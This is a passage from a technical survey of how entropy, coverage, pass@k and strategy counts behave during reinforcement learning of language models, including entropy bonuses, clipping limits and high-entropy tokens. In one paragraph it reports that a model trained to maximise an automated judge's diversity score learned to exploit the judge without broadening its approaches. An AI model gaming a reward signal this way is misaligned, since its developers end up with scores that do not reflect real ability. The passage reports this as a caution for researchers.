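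Even with a sensible definition of a state, an agent that visits more states doesn't necessarily learn more. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At startup the agent must choose between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display of random digits and colours whose odds it already knows. Inspecting the machine leaves the display off. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the paper's count-based novelty bonus skips the inspection.

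They prove a similar result for visitation entropy in a three-state environment, where every optimal policy skips the informative action, moves to a random state and stays there. The agent's visits look well spread when pooled over many runs, even though it stays in one state in each run. These results concern optimal policies, so better training would not help. However, the examples are constructed, and the paper also gives conditions under which such bonuses lead to good exploration.

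Together with Yang and colleagues' attention to what the agent can reach, this marks a shift since 2018, when Hazan and colleagues' main example was spreading visits as evenly as possible. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) lets the user weight some states and actions more heavily, and a single parameter shifts the emphasis from average coverage to the least-explored cases. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) measures coverage with kernels (similarity scores between states) and notes that covering new ground within one episode generally requires the agent to remember where it has been. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026), Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni calculate a policy with high visitation entropy without repeatedly running the agent to estimate its visits, though so far only in deterministic gridworlds.

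### From mazes to answers

A language model's state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Each token therefore creates a new state, and every answer has perfect coverage if we count states literally. The same would happen in the corridor if the state included a clock, because both walkers would visit 101 distinct states in 100 steps. Coverage of text is meaningful only once we define which texts count as the same.

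*BODHI* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by giving language models mazes to solve in text. A hall cell has one way in and one way out, so the model has nothing to decide and any entropy there is waste. Across about 5,000 hall cells, models trained with reinforcement learning had significantly lower entropy than the others. But their choices had also narrowed where several moves were valid. When the experimenters masked invalid moves, the model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than one trained by distillation (on another model's outputs), despite being more accurate without the mask. A fall in entropy can therefore include both useful and harmful losses of randomness.

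Outside mazes, distinct final answers are the easiest thing to count, but the count is a crude measure. If a problem has one correct answer, sixteen attempts that end in ten different numbers include at least nine wrong ones. Varied answers help while the model is still searching for the right one, but once it can find that answer, more variety may just mean more mistakes.

Pass@k counts solved problems instead. It is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves, so it treats each problem as a place and asks whether the model can get there at all. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

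1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If its success rate per attempt rises to 3%, that chance rises to 86%. Pass@64 can therefore rise a lot even if the model has only become more reliable at the one method it already had.

### Twenty problems against nineteen

Verma used pass@k on 30 mathematics problems to test whether 200 steps of reinforcement learning had enabled Qwen3-14B, an open model, to solve problems it couldn't before or had only made it more reliable. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts per problem the original model solved 20 problems and the trained model 19. The trained model solved none of the ten that the original had missed, and failed on one that the original had solved. Verma concluded that training had sharpened the model without expanding its abilities,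 and cancelled a longer run.

A difference of one problem is weak evidence of a loss. A problem that a model solves once in 50 attempts on average has a 27% chance of going unsolved in 64, so the lost problem could be bad luck. The ten unsolved problems are more informative, but they don't rule out that training brought some such problems within reach. If it had done so for a quarter of them, the chance of no success among ten would still be about one in 18. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems are too few for a tight estimate and limits the conclusion to this training setup.

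Larger comparisons don't show a general loss. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports pass@64 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, before training and after many variants of it:

| Training | Final entropy, in nats | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 68.4% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 67.7% |
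| Standard GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov, which limits the updates that reduce entropy most | 0.209 | 75.8% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 73.5% |

Ordinary training raised pass@64 by six points here, although the average on the two benchmarks outside mathematics fell by about two. The four variants that finished below 0.02 nats scored between 67.7% and 71.3%, so very low entropy was associated with lower pass@64. The relationship disappears above about 0.1 nats. The last row has more than seven times the entropy of standard GRPO and a slightly lower pass@64.

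The same experiments also rule out one easily computed substitute, the share of distinct word sequences in a model's answers. This share followed entropy closely during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, so logging it alongside entropy would add little information.

### One strategy or several

Pass@k can't distinguish a model that solves a problem in four ways from one that repeats a single method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts approaches. Two correct solutions count as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. A language model groups the correct solutions by approach, and the measure, cov@16, is the expected number of groups among 16 correct solutions. The number of correct solutions is fixed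 because a more accurate model would otherwise have more chances to show a second approach.

On 469 problems that each had at least three known approaches, training moved the two measures in opposite directions:

| | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after GRPO | Approaches before | Approaches after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 64.4% | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% | 71.7% | 1.96 | 1.76 |

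Both models solved more problems but used fewer approaches. Methods designed to preserve diversity often made this narrowing worse. One method rewarded differences in wording, and the larger model learned to vary its phrasing. Its pass@32 rose to 72.2%, but it used only 1.52 approaches, fewer than with GRPO alone.

*EliteReplay* (2026) uses a related count, U@k, which is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k attempts, whether or not each attempt is right. If every problem has only one correct strategy in the sample, U@k equals pass@k. U@k can rise through either accuracy or variety, so it doesn't separate the two. The paper's measure of strategy retention is more specific. It covers questions where the original model had at least two correct strategies and records which of them survive training.

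It is tempting to skip the judge and simply restrict entropy to correct answers. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, define effective entropy in this way:

H_eff = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), summed over correct answers y

Varied wrong answers add nothing to it. If p₊ is the probability of a correct answer and H₊ is the entropy over whole correct answers, the definition works out as

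H_eff = p₊ (H₊ − ln p₊)

For an answer of 1,000 tokens at 0.2 nats each, H₊ is about 200 nats, so raising accuracy from 25% to 50% raises H_eff from about 50 to 100 nats. A second, equally common strategy adds at most ln 2 nats to H₊, or about 0.35 nats to H_eff at 50% accuracy, which is negligible compared with the contribution from varied wording. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that effective entropy mixes accuracy with diversity, and they evaluate strategies separately, using equal numbers of correct answers. Effective entropy helped as a training bonus in their experiments, but it would be a poor way to count strategies.

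Entropy and strategy counts sometimes agree. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), a method that gives more reward to uncommon solution ideas kept token entropy higher than GRPO did and improved coverage of those ideas.

### Choosing what counts as the same

Every measure in this section depends on someone deciding which differences matter. If the categories are too fine, noise counts as discovery. Hazan and colleagues reduced their robot's 29 state dimensions to seven before dividing them into bins, which still left 194 million cells. Each estimate used 100,000 steps, so even an agent that never repeated a cell could have visited only about one in 2,000. They also reported the number of distinct floor positions the agent visited, which is much easier to interpret. The problem is worse with camera images. Yang and colleagues warn that almost every image is unique, so counts are nearly uniform and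 no longer indicate novelty.

Categories that are too coarse hide real differences. Dividing the corridor into blocks of 200 cells could put both walkers in the same block for the whole episode. A reasonable rule is to separate two states when the difference between them could affect the reward, now or later. A definition can be tested on a policy known to be useless, such as one that keeps the agent in front of the television. If that policy scores well, the definition needs changing.

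Even people disagree about whether two solutions use the same strategy. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed on 80% of solution pairs, and the automated judge matched the final human labels on 85%. On standard text measures, simple rewording could make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than two with different approaches. The judge was reliable enough for measurement, but it failed as a reward. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to maximise the judge's diversity score, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences without broadening its approaches. Strategy counts are therefore safest when used only for measurement, not as a training objective. They also don't show whether the model is responding to the prompt, a problem discussed later in the RAGEN-2 case.

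The costs differ widely:

| Measure | What counts as the same | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and visitation entropy | Positions in the same cell | One counter per cell |
| Approximate counts | Observations within a set distance | A comparison with every stored observation, for each new one |
| Distinct final answers | Matching answers | Almost none, using the groups that GRPO already samples |
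| Pass@64 | All correct answers to one problem | 64 answers per problem |
| Strategy count | Correct answers that a judge groups together | The sampled answers and the judge |

Pass@64 takes relatively little compute if the test set is small. Thirty problems need 1,920 answers, less than half of the 4,096 that *Revisiting Entropy* sampled for each training batch, and Verma's whole comparison cost about three dollars. But one measurement on the 500 problems of MATH500 would take 32,000 answers, nearly eight batches. A practical compromise is to log distinct answers at every step, run pass@k on a small fixed set at each checkpoint, and count strategies only when the other measures diverge.

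### A change in behaviour before the reward fell

Few of these studies report when their measures changed relative to the score. Verma does, in the chapter "Strategy Collapse Comes First". Verma tracked the number of turns a search agent took per episode, where a turn is one search or reading step. In four related runs with an experimental way of combining rewards, the turn count became erratic and spiked about 15 training steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb from these runs, Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count passes 1.5 times its baseline.

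Turn count describes what the agent is doing in its environment and is easy to log, but it doesn't measure coverage, since an agent can take more turns without finding anything new. The evidence for the 15-step warning is thin. All four runs failed, including one that crashed and one that ran out of memory, and the chapter doesn't report how often turn count spikes in healthy runs. The warning is also measured against the training reward. A held-out score can fall earlier, in which case the real warning would be shorter than 15 steps or come too late.

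## Magistral: one entropy bonus, two datasets, opposite results

An entropy bonus that is too weak for one dataset can be far too strong for another. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning models, describes training a three-billion-parameter model on two datasets with the same entropy coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained only on mathematics problems, but rose out of control when the dataset also included programming problems.

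Mistral dropped the entropy bonus and raised GRPO's upper clipping limit instead. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the objective stops rewarding further increases. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. The limit therefore mainly restricts unlikely tokens, and raising it to 28% lets them grow more. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced this change as "clip-higher". In Mistral's runs, the higher limit kept entropy up on mathematics and let it decline on the mixture.

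Rastogi and colleagues preferred the higher limit because its effect was less erratic than the bonus's. They also tried a KL penalty, but it mostly hindered training, which is supposed to take the model far from where it started. They still had to adjust the higher limit between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable, and they used 0.3 for a smaller model that started with much less entropy.

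### Why a fixed bonus can run away

A bonus changes the policy through the gradient of the entropy, which contains the factor of 1 + ln p mentioned in the first section:

∇H = −Σₐ (1 + ln p(a)) ∇p(a)

Because probabilities sum to one, the change in entropy depends only on differences in ln p. Moving a small amount of probability δ from a token at 90% to an alternative at 10% raises entropy by δ × ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2δ. Moving the same amount to a junk token at 10⁻⁷ raises it by 16δ, so the bonus rewards that move about seven times as much.

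That price is not the size of the update. A language model computes a score z for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gradient for a single score is

∂H/∂z(a) = −p(a) (ln p(a) + H)

The factor p(a) makes this effect tiny for any one junk token, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The danger is that all the scores depend on shared weights, so an update can raise the scores of thousands of junk tokens in the tail together.

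The reward pushes back, because junk makes answers fail. A simple model shows why the outcome can depend on the data. As in the first section, suppose that answers have 1,000 tokens, that a share ε of the probability at every position leaks evenly into 100,000 junk tokens, and (too strictly) that one junk token ruins an answer. Without junk, the model would solve the problem with probability p₀. If training weights the reward and the entropy equally at every token, apart from the coefficient β, the junk share grows when

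β [ ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln 100,000 ] > p₀ (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁹

The left side is what the bonus pays for each unit of probability moved to junk at one position. The right side is the expected reward lost. With β = 0.005:

| Junk share per token | Bonus gained | Reward lost if p₀ = 50% | Reward lost if p₀ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.104 | 0.452 | 0.090 |
| 0.1% | 0.092 | 0.184 | 0.037 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.00002 | 0.000004 |

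On the easier problems, the reward can close a leak of 0.1% but not one of 1%. At 1%, nearly every answer already contains junk, so one more junk token barely lowers the expected reward. The threshold is about 0.17%. On the harder problems, an entropy bonus with the same coefficient increases junk at every leak rate in the table.

This may explain Mistral's opposite results, but Rastogi and colleagues did not test it, and the mixture may have differed from the mathematics problems in other ways.

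Hu and colleagues point out that lowering entropy harmlessly drives negligible probabilities toward zero, while raising it pushes probability into the tail and ultimately toward a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 152,064 tokens, that uniform distribution has an entropy of 11.9 nats.

Their own method relies mostly on lowering entropy, which is the safe direction. For half of the attempts at each problem, they add a random number to the prompt and train the model to be more certain of its answer given that number. For the other half, they apply a mild entropy bonus. Different numbers can then lead to different solutions, each with little token-level noise.

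They also tested whether the tail causes the damage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with different bonuses and scored it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.6% |
| GRPO without a bonus | 57.9% |
| Bonus over the full vocabulary | 53.2% |
| Bonus over likely tokens only | 58.1% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 62.1% |

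Removing the tail from the bonus repaired the damage, which supports their explanation, but the score was only 0.2 points higher than with no bonus. One problem counts for 3.3 points here, so even the loss from the full bonus amounts to less than two problems. Hu and colleagues also did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so even that loss is weak evidence.

### When a larger bonus helped

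He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared two entropy bonuses in preliminary runs for the Skywork reasoning models. A coefficient of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse more effectively than 0.001 and produced higher test scores.

The result didn't carry over to their next setup. Starting from a partly trained mathematics model, they tried five constant coefficients. With the four from 0.0005 to 0.01, entropy rose sharply and the model was ruined, sooner at larger coefficients. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. If a safe constant existed in that setup, it was between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

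Their report, which came out shortly before Mistral's, also includes a cleaner test of how much the choice of data matters. Two runs had identical settings, including a coefficient of 0.001, but used different datasets of mathematics problems. Entropy fell steadily on one dataset and rose steadily on the other, so the trend can reverse without adding programming problems.

| Setup | Coefficient | What happened to entropy |
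|---|---|---|
| Skywork, preliminary runs | 0.001 | Collapsed |
| | 0.005 | Stayed higher, with better test scores |
| Skywork, partly trained model | 0.0001 | Fell toward zero |
| | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Exploded |
| Skywork, two mathematics datasets | 0.001 | Fell on one, rose on the other |

An entropy coefficient of 0.005 was the best choice in one setup and destroyed the model in another, so a coefficient from someone else's successful run is little more than a starting point. The AI company Applied Compute describes tuning a fixed coefficient as a "knife-edge". In its experience, the workable range is narrow and shifts during training, so a fixed bonus usually only delays collapse.

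### Adjusting the coefficient and shrinking the vocabulary

If the right coefficient changes during a run, training can adjust it automatically. He, Liu and colleagues set a target entropy of 0.2. The coefficient starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target, and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above it. They apply the bonus only when entropy is at or below the target.

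Two steps below the target bring the coefficient to 0.01, a value that caused entropy to explode when it was held constant. The cutoff above the target probably makes such large values tolerable.

He, Liu and colleagues tested the controller on a training setup that made four updates per batch of answers and had collapsed without an entropy bonus. The controller prevented the collapse and raised test scores, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the full-vocabulary bonus was raising the probability of unintended tokens, and they recommend the controller only for runs with one or two updates per batch.

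A controller also makes the entropy curve less informative, because it targets a certain amount of entropy regardless of its source. The leaking model from the first section, at 0.205 nats, would be almost exactly on Skywork's target. Plotting the coefficient as well helps, because if entropy keeps climbing after the bonus has switched off, something else must be raising it.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, by Han Shen, combines an adaptive coefficient with a smaller vocabulary. Shen first derives an upper limit on how far a policy trained with a bonus can fall short of the best one. Part of that limit is

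β [ T ln V − ln N ]

where T is the maximum answer length, V the vocabulary size and N the number of optimal answers. With a coefficient of 0.002, answers of up to 3,072 tokens and about 152,000 tokens to choose from, β T ln V is about 73, although the reward for an answer cannot exceed 1. Unless an astronomical number of answers are optimal, the limit therefore guarantees nothing. This doesn't prove that the bonus does harm. In a small synthetic test with 100,000 actions, an ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

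Shen's remedy is a bonus on a restricted entropy like the one in the first section, but it discards the least likely 33% of tokens in the vocabulary in one setup and 25% in the other. About 100,000 tokens remain even after the larger cut, so this removes much less of the tail than keeping only the tokens that hold 95% of the probability.

The coefficient then adjusts to keep this restricted entropy within a band. In the first setup, the band was 0.15 to 0.24, and when entropy was outside it, the coefficient changed at each step by 0.002 times the entropy's distance from the band. At an entropy of 0.34, for example, the coefficient would fall by 0.0002 per step. These adjustments are much gentler than those under Skywork's rule, but the coefficient can't fall below 0.0006, so the bonus never switches off.

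Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the best checkpoints scored:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| With an ordinary fixed bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| With Shen's method | 46.8% | 64.4% |

Choosing the best checkpoint hides any damage a bonus does later in the run. In the first setup, entropy under the fixed bonus began to fluctuate wildly after about 175 steps, and the test score stopped improving around the same time. The fluctuation therefore gave little or no warning of the plateau.

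When Shen kept the vocabulary restriction but held the coefficient constant, entropy still exploded midway through training, and the answers grew longer with repeated reasoning. Test scores were similar to those with the adaptive coefficient, so the extra text used more computing time without improving accuracy.

### Explosions without a bonus

Entropy can still run away with the bonus switched off. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base using DAPO with an upper clipping limit of 0.28. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. Accuracy also rose quickly for most of this period, so an alarm based on entropy alone would have gone off while the model was still improving. After about step 100, entropy stayed high and volatile while accuracy levelled off.

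Wu and colleagues call this an entropy explosion, although it was much milder than the gibberish described earlier. By step 80, high entropy no longer meant that the model was considering many alternatives. The words at its most uncertain positions had become less varied. At step 20 they included many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps", but later they were mostly formulaic connectives such as "so" and "let".

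They then split entropy by the sign of each answer's advantage and found that most of the growth came from answers with negative advantages. This fits the probability threshold that Wang, Xie and colleagues derived. Penalising a token above the threshold raises entropy, and even wrong answers consist mostly of likely tokens.

The remedy changes the baseline against which GRPO compares each answer. If at most 60% of the answers to a problem are right, only the right answers affect the policy; otherwise, only the wrong ones do. About 80% of answers then had an advantage of zero, which removed many of the penalties that had been driving entropy up. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 39.7% to 48.2%, while pass@16 barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.6%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not solve many new ones.

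Clipping itself can push entropy in either direction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate its effects from the reward's. In one of the two idealised versions of training they analyse, the change in entropy at a position is proportional, to a first approximation, to

E[A r] + P_low E_low[A⁻ r] − P_high E_high[A⁺ r], where r = −ln π(a|s) − H(s)

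A is the advantage, and A⁻ and A⁺ are the sizes of its negative and positive parts. P_low is the probability of choosing a token whose probability has fallen past the lower limit, and E_low averages over such tokens. P_high and E_high are the equivalents for the upper limit. The quantity r is positive for tokens less likely than exp(−H).

In a pretrained language model, a few likely tokens hold most of the probability, so the tokens that reach either limit are usually unlikely. The lower limit raises entropy by keeping their probabilities from falling further, while the upper limit lowers entropy by keeping them from rising. If rewards are random and symmetric around zero, the first term vanishes, but clipping can still change entropy. Park and colleagues stress that the direction of each effect depends on the shape of the distribution and would not hold for every policy.

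So Mistral's higher clipping limit removes a force that lowers entropy, whereas a bonus adds one that raises it. The higher limit is also more selective than a bonus, because it acts only through tokens that the model has sampled in better-than-average answers, but it can still be set too high. In Skywork's runs with four updates per batch, limits of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented collapse and improved test scores. At 0.28, entropy rose sharply and the scores did not improve. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on AIME 2024 of 32.3% with a limit of 0.20, 40.6% with 0.26 and 39.7% with 0.28, so collapse at the low end reduced accuracy more than excess entropy at the high end did. Petrenko and colleagues propose adjusting the clipping limits automatically, much as others adjust the bonus.

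### What to log alongside the bonus

Some of the useful diagnostics come directly from these experiments, while others are inferences from the mathematics.

| Measurement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Entropy by data source | Measured in separate runs on different datasets. Splitting one mixed run is an inference. |
| Entropy by sign of the advantage | Measured during training by Wu and colleagues |
| Probability outside the likeliest tokens | Inferred from the entropy gradient and Hu and colleagues' test of the tail |
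| Bonus gradient relative to reward gradient | Inferred from the training objective |

Measuring entropy separately for each data source matters because opposite trends can cancel out. If mathematics and programming supply equal numbers of tokens, and entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.10 nats on one and rises from 0.30 to 0.50 on the other, the average stays at 0.30. Mistral's comparison shows that adding programming problems changed the overall trend, but it doesn't show whether entropy rose on the programming problems, the mathematics problems or both. Logging each source separately would show this and add almost no overhead. Skywork's result is a reason to split by dataset as well as by subject.

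**The probability outside the likeliest tokens** is one minus the total probability of, say, the top 20 tokens at each position. The acceptable level is lower for longer answers. Some tokens outside the top 20 will be reasonable, so a rise above the run's starting level is more informative than the level itself.

**The gradient ratio** is the size of the bonus gradient divided by the size of the reward gradient, with each computed separately on the same batch. This takes extra computation, so it makes sense to do it only every few dozen steps. The ratio should include β and, ideally, be split by data source. It can rise without any change in β if fewer problems produce both right and wrong answers, because problems whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute to the bonus but not to the reward gradient. He, Liu and colleagues exclude those problems from their batches for this reason.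 The later RAGEN-2 case covers this imbalance in more detail.

We don't know how much warning the two inferred measurements would give. In the simple model above, the junk share passes its tipping point while more than a sixth of answers are still free of junk, so it should be visible before the score reaches zero, though a real run would have to confirm that.

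## Mathematical reasoning: which tokens and states carry the entropy

Most tokens in a written mathematics solution involve hardly any choice. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the open reasoning model Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of answers to competition problems, and calculated the entropy at each token. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. A fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two options (0.693). The top fifth therefore contributed at least 0.134 nats to the average entropy, and the bottom half at most 0.005.

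Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, but entropy measures only the model's uncertainty about which token to choose. At a fork, that choice must also determine how the answer continues.

### Splitting by percentile, role and position

An engineer can split tokens by entropy percentile without labels, by sorting each batch's tokens by entropy and logging percentiles such as the median and the 80th next to the mean. In a healthy run, the lower percentiles should barely move. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 1,360 steps, the entropy of low-entropy tokens stayed within a narrow range. About 87% of the positions in the trained model's top fifth by entropy were also in the original model's top fifth.

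A role split groups tokens by function, such as connectives, numbers, formatting and, for agents, the fixed syntax of tool calls. Among frequent tokens, connectives such as "however" and "because" and words that set up an argument, such as "suppose", had the highest average entropy. Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest. Rising entropy in formatting or tool syntax is therefore suspicious, since there is usually only one correct way to close a bracket. Word lists are only a rough guide because entropy is a property of the position, before a token is sampled. If the model splits probability between a number and a word, the entropy is counted under whichever it samples.

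When splitting entropy by position, it helps to divide every answer into the same number of parts, because answers differ in length. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares models before and after reinforcement learning and finds the largest differences near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. The team links the early changes to broad choices of approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. These differences between models are not entropy measurements, but they suggest that early and late uncertainty have different causes.

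High-entropy tokens also tend to cluster, so counting them can overstate the number of separate decisions. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, observe that entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, while the model works out the consequences. They therefore look for jumps in entropy from one token to the next. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that the forking points selected by its token-entropy baseline cluster in the same way. Requiring those points to be at least a tenth of the answer's length apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3.

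### What the split shows about the leak

In the running example, the certain tokens account for 95% of the leak's effect on mean entropy. Their entropy went from 0 to 0.17 nats, while the number of real choices stayed the same. The table compares the leak with a model that has a similar mean because it has five more two-way forks in every 20 tokens:

| | Original | With the leak | With five more forks |
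|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, in nats | 0.035 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Median entropy, in nats | 0 | 0.171 | 0 |
| Tokens above 0.672 nats | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 6 in 20 |

The median is especially sensitive to a leak. A leak of only 0.1% would raise it to 0.019 nats, about twice the level that half of Qwen3-8B's tokens stayed below. With a leak that small, more than a third of 1,000-token answers would still contain no junk. This calculation suggests that the median could give an early warning, but none of the studies in this section tracked it during a real decline.

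The cutoff should be a fixed number of nats, chosen at the start of the run. A cutoff at the top 20% always selects 20% of the tokens, so the count can't change. In the example, the top fifth is the fork and three certain tokens. The leak doubles this group's mean entropy from 0.17 to 0.34 nats, which would look like more exploration at the forks. Some training methods adapt the cutoff instead, because they use it to select tokens rather than count them. *SPINE* (2025) warns that a fixed percentage selects too many or too few tokens when overall entropy shifts between prompts or training steps, and sets a threshold for each answer from that answer's entropy distribution.

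Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary entropy bonus raises entropy at tokens where the model is already certain, and they tested separately how much harm randomness does there. They varied the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities as it rises, for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Accuracy was much better when they raised the temperature at the uncertain tokens than at the others, where the model could start to write nonsense. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more at the uncertain tokens. The experiment changed the randomness directly, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it tested a finished model rather than one in training.

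### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues then asked which tokens a model needs to learn from. They trained three base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. In one version, every token contributed to the update. In the other, only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch did. They scored each model on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

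| | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | Six-benchmark average, all tokens | Six-benchmark average, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The biggest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model went from 45.6% to 56.7%, or about three more of the 30 problems. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse than training on all tokens.

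The percentage of tokens used mattered little for the smallest model. For the two larger ones, using 10% was slightly worse than using 20%, and using every token was clearly worse. The 20% version also had higher overall entropy than the 10%, 50% and 100% versions, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it explored better. But its answers were also longer, by 24% on average for the largest model and 61% for the middle one, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

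The evidence outside the Qwen family is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B got only about 1% of the training problems right, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B. The top-fifth version then scored higher, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing. *EARL* (2025) applied the idea to code that describes computer chips, with a separate entropy cutoff for each response, and reports more stable training.

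The highest-entropy fifth of tokens may be enough to learn from, but that doesn't mean the rest should be left out. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, argue that removing all the low-entropy tokens can make training unstable. They keep those tokens and apply a KL penalty to them, which is stronger where updates tend to reduce entropy most. Their full method, which also orders the problems from easy to hard, outperformed other entropy-based methods on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) also trains all tokens together, with different constraints for high- and low-entropy tokens.

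Papers also disagree about where entropy collapse begins. *SCOPE*, an ACL 2026 paper, finds that a few decision points drive it, whereas Cao and colleagues emphasise tokens whose entropy is already low. Both could be right, because a decision point becomes a low-entropy token once training has made the model consistently choose one option.

### Where training changes the model

Verma measured which tokens' probabilities changed most after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The original model wrote the first 64 tokens of an answer to each of 32 mathematics prompts, always choosing its most likely token. Across these 2,048 tokens, the original model's entropy had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the change in the token's log-probability after training. The half of the tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top 5% for 49.9%.

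The measurement itself produces part of this correlation. Suppose training raises a token's score by 1 relative to its alternatives. The token's log-probability rises by 0.38 if its probability was 50%, but by only 0.0006 if it was 99.9%. Even random changes to all the scores would therefore show up mostly at uncertain tokens. The pattern also appears outside reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical*, a model trained to imitate example answers changed mostly at high-entropy positions, even more so than a model trained with DAPO, although the original model may have had higher entropy on the imitation model's answers.

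The probe also covers only the openings of answers, where the Pilot Team found the largest differences. Verma expects the same pattern in agents that use tools but hasn't measured it. Most importantly, a correlation between entropy and change can't show that the changes at uncertain tokens made the model better at mathematics.

The Pilot Team tested cause and effect by swapping tokens between models. They let the original Qwen2.5-32B write an answer but compared its next-token probabilities with those of the trained model at every step. Where the two differed by more than a threshold, the trained model chose the token, and then the original model continued. They also ran the reverse experiment, inserting the original model's choices into the trained model's answers. On AIME 2024:

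| Training method | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Trained choices into the original | 38 (3.9%) | From 8.2% to over 25% |
| GRPO | Original choices into the trained | 29 (5%) | From 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained choices into the original | 280 (7.8%) | From 8.2% to over 44% |
| DAPO | Original choices into the trained | 173 (10.1%) | From 44.8% to under 8.5% |

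Swapping only a few of the tokens on which the models disagreed was enough to make the result resemble the other model, whereas swapping all of them would have to do so. Accuracy also changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token.

However, the swaps targeted positions where the models disagreed, not positions with high entropy. With GRPO, the models disagreed mainly where the original model had been uncertain, but with DAPO they also disagreed at many positions where it had been confident. In a comparison on a smaller model, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 increased the proportion of such positions. Logging only the high-entropy tokens could therefore miss some of what DAPO changes.

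### Testing a fork by resampling

Many uncertain tokens concern only wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives the example of a model's uncertainty between "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens used to plan the next stage of a solution. Most of these planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

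Entropy can't separate such a case from a real fork, and neither can the overall success rate. Consider two positions where the model chooses evenly between options A and B:

| | Entropy, in nats | Correct after A | Correct after B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
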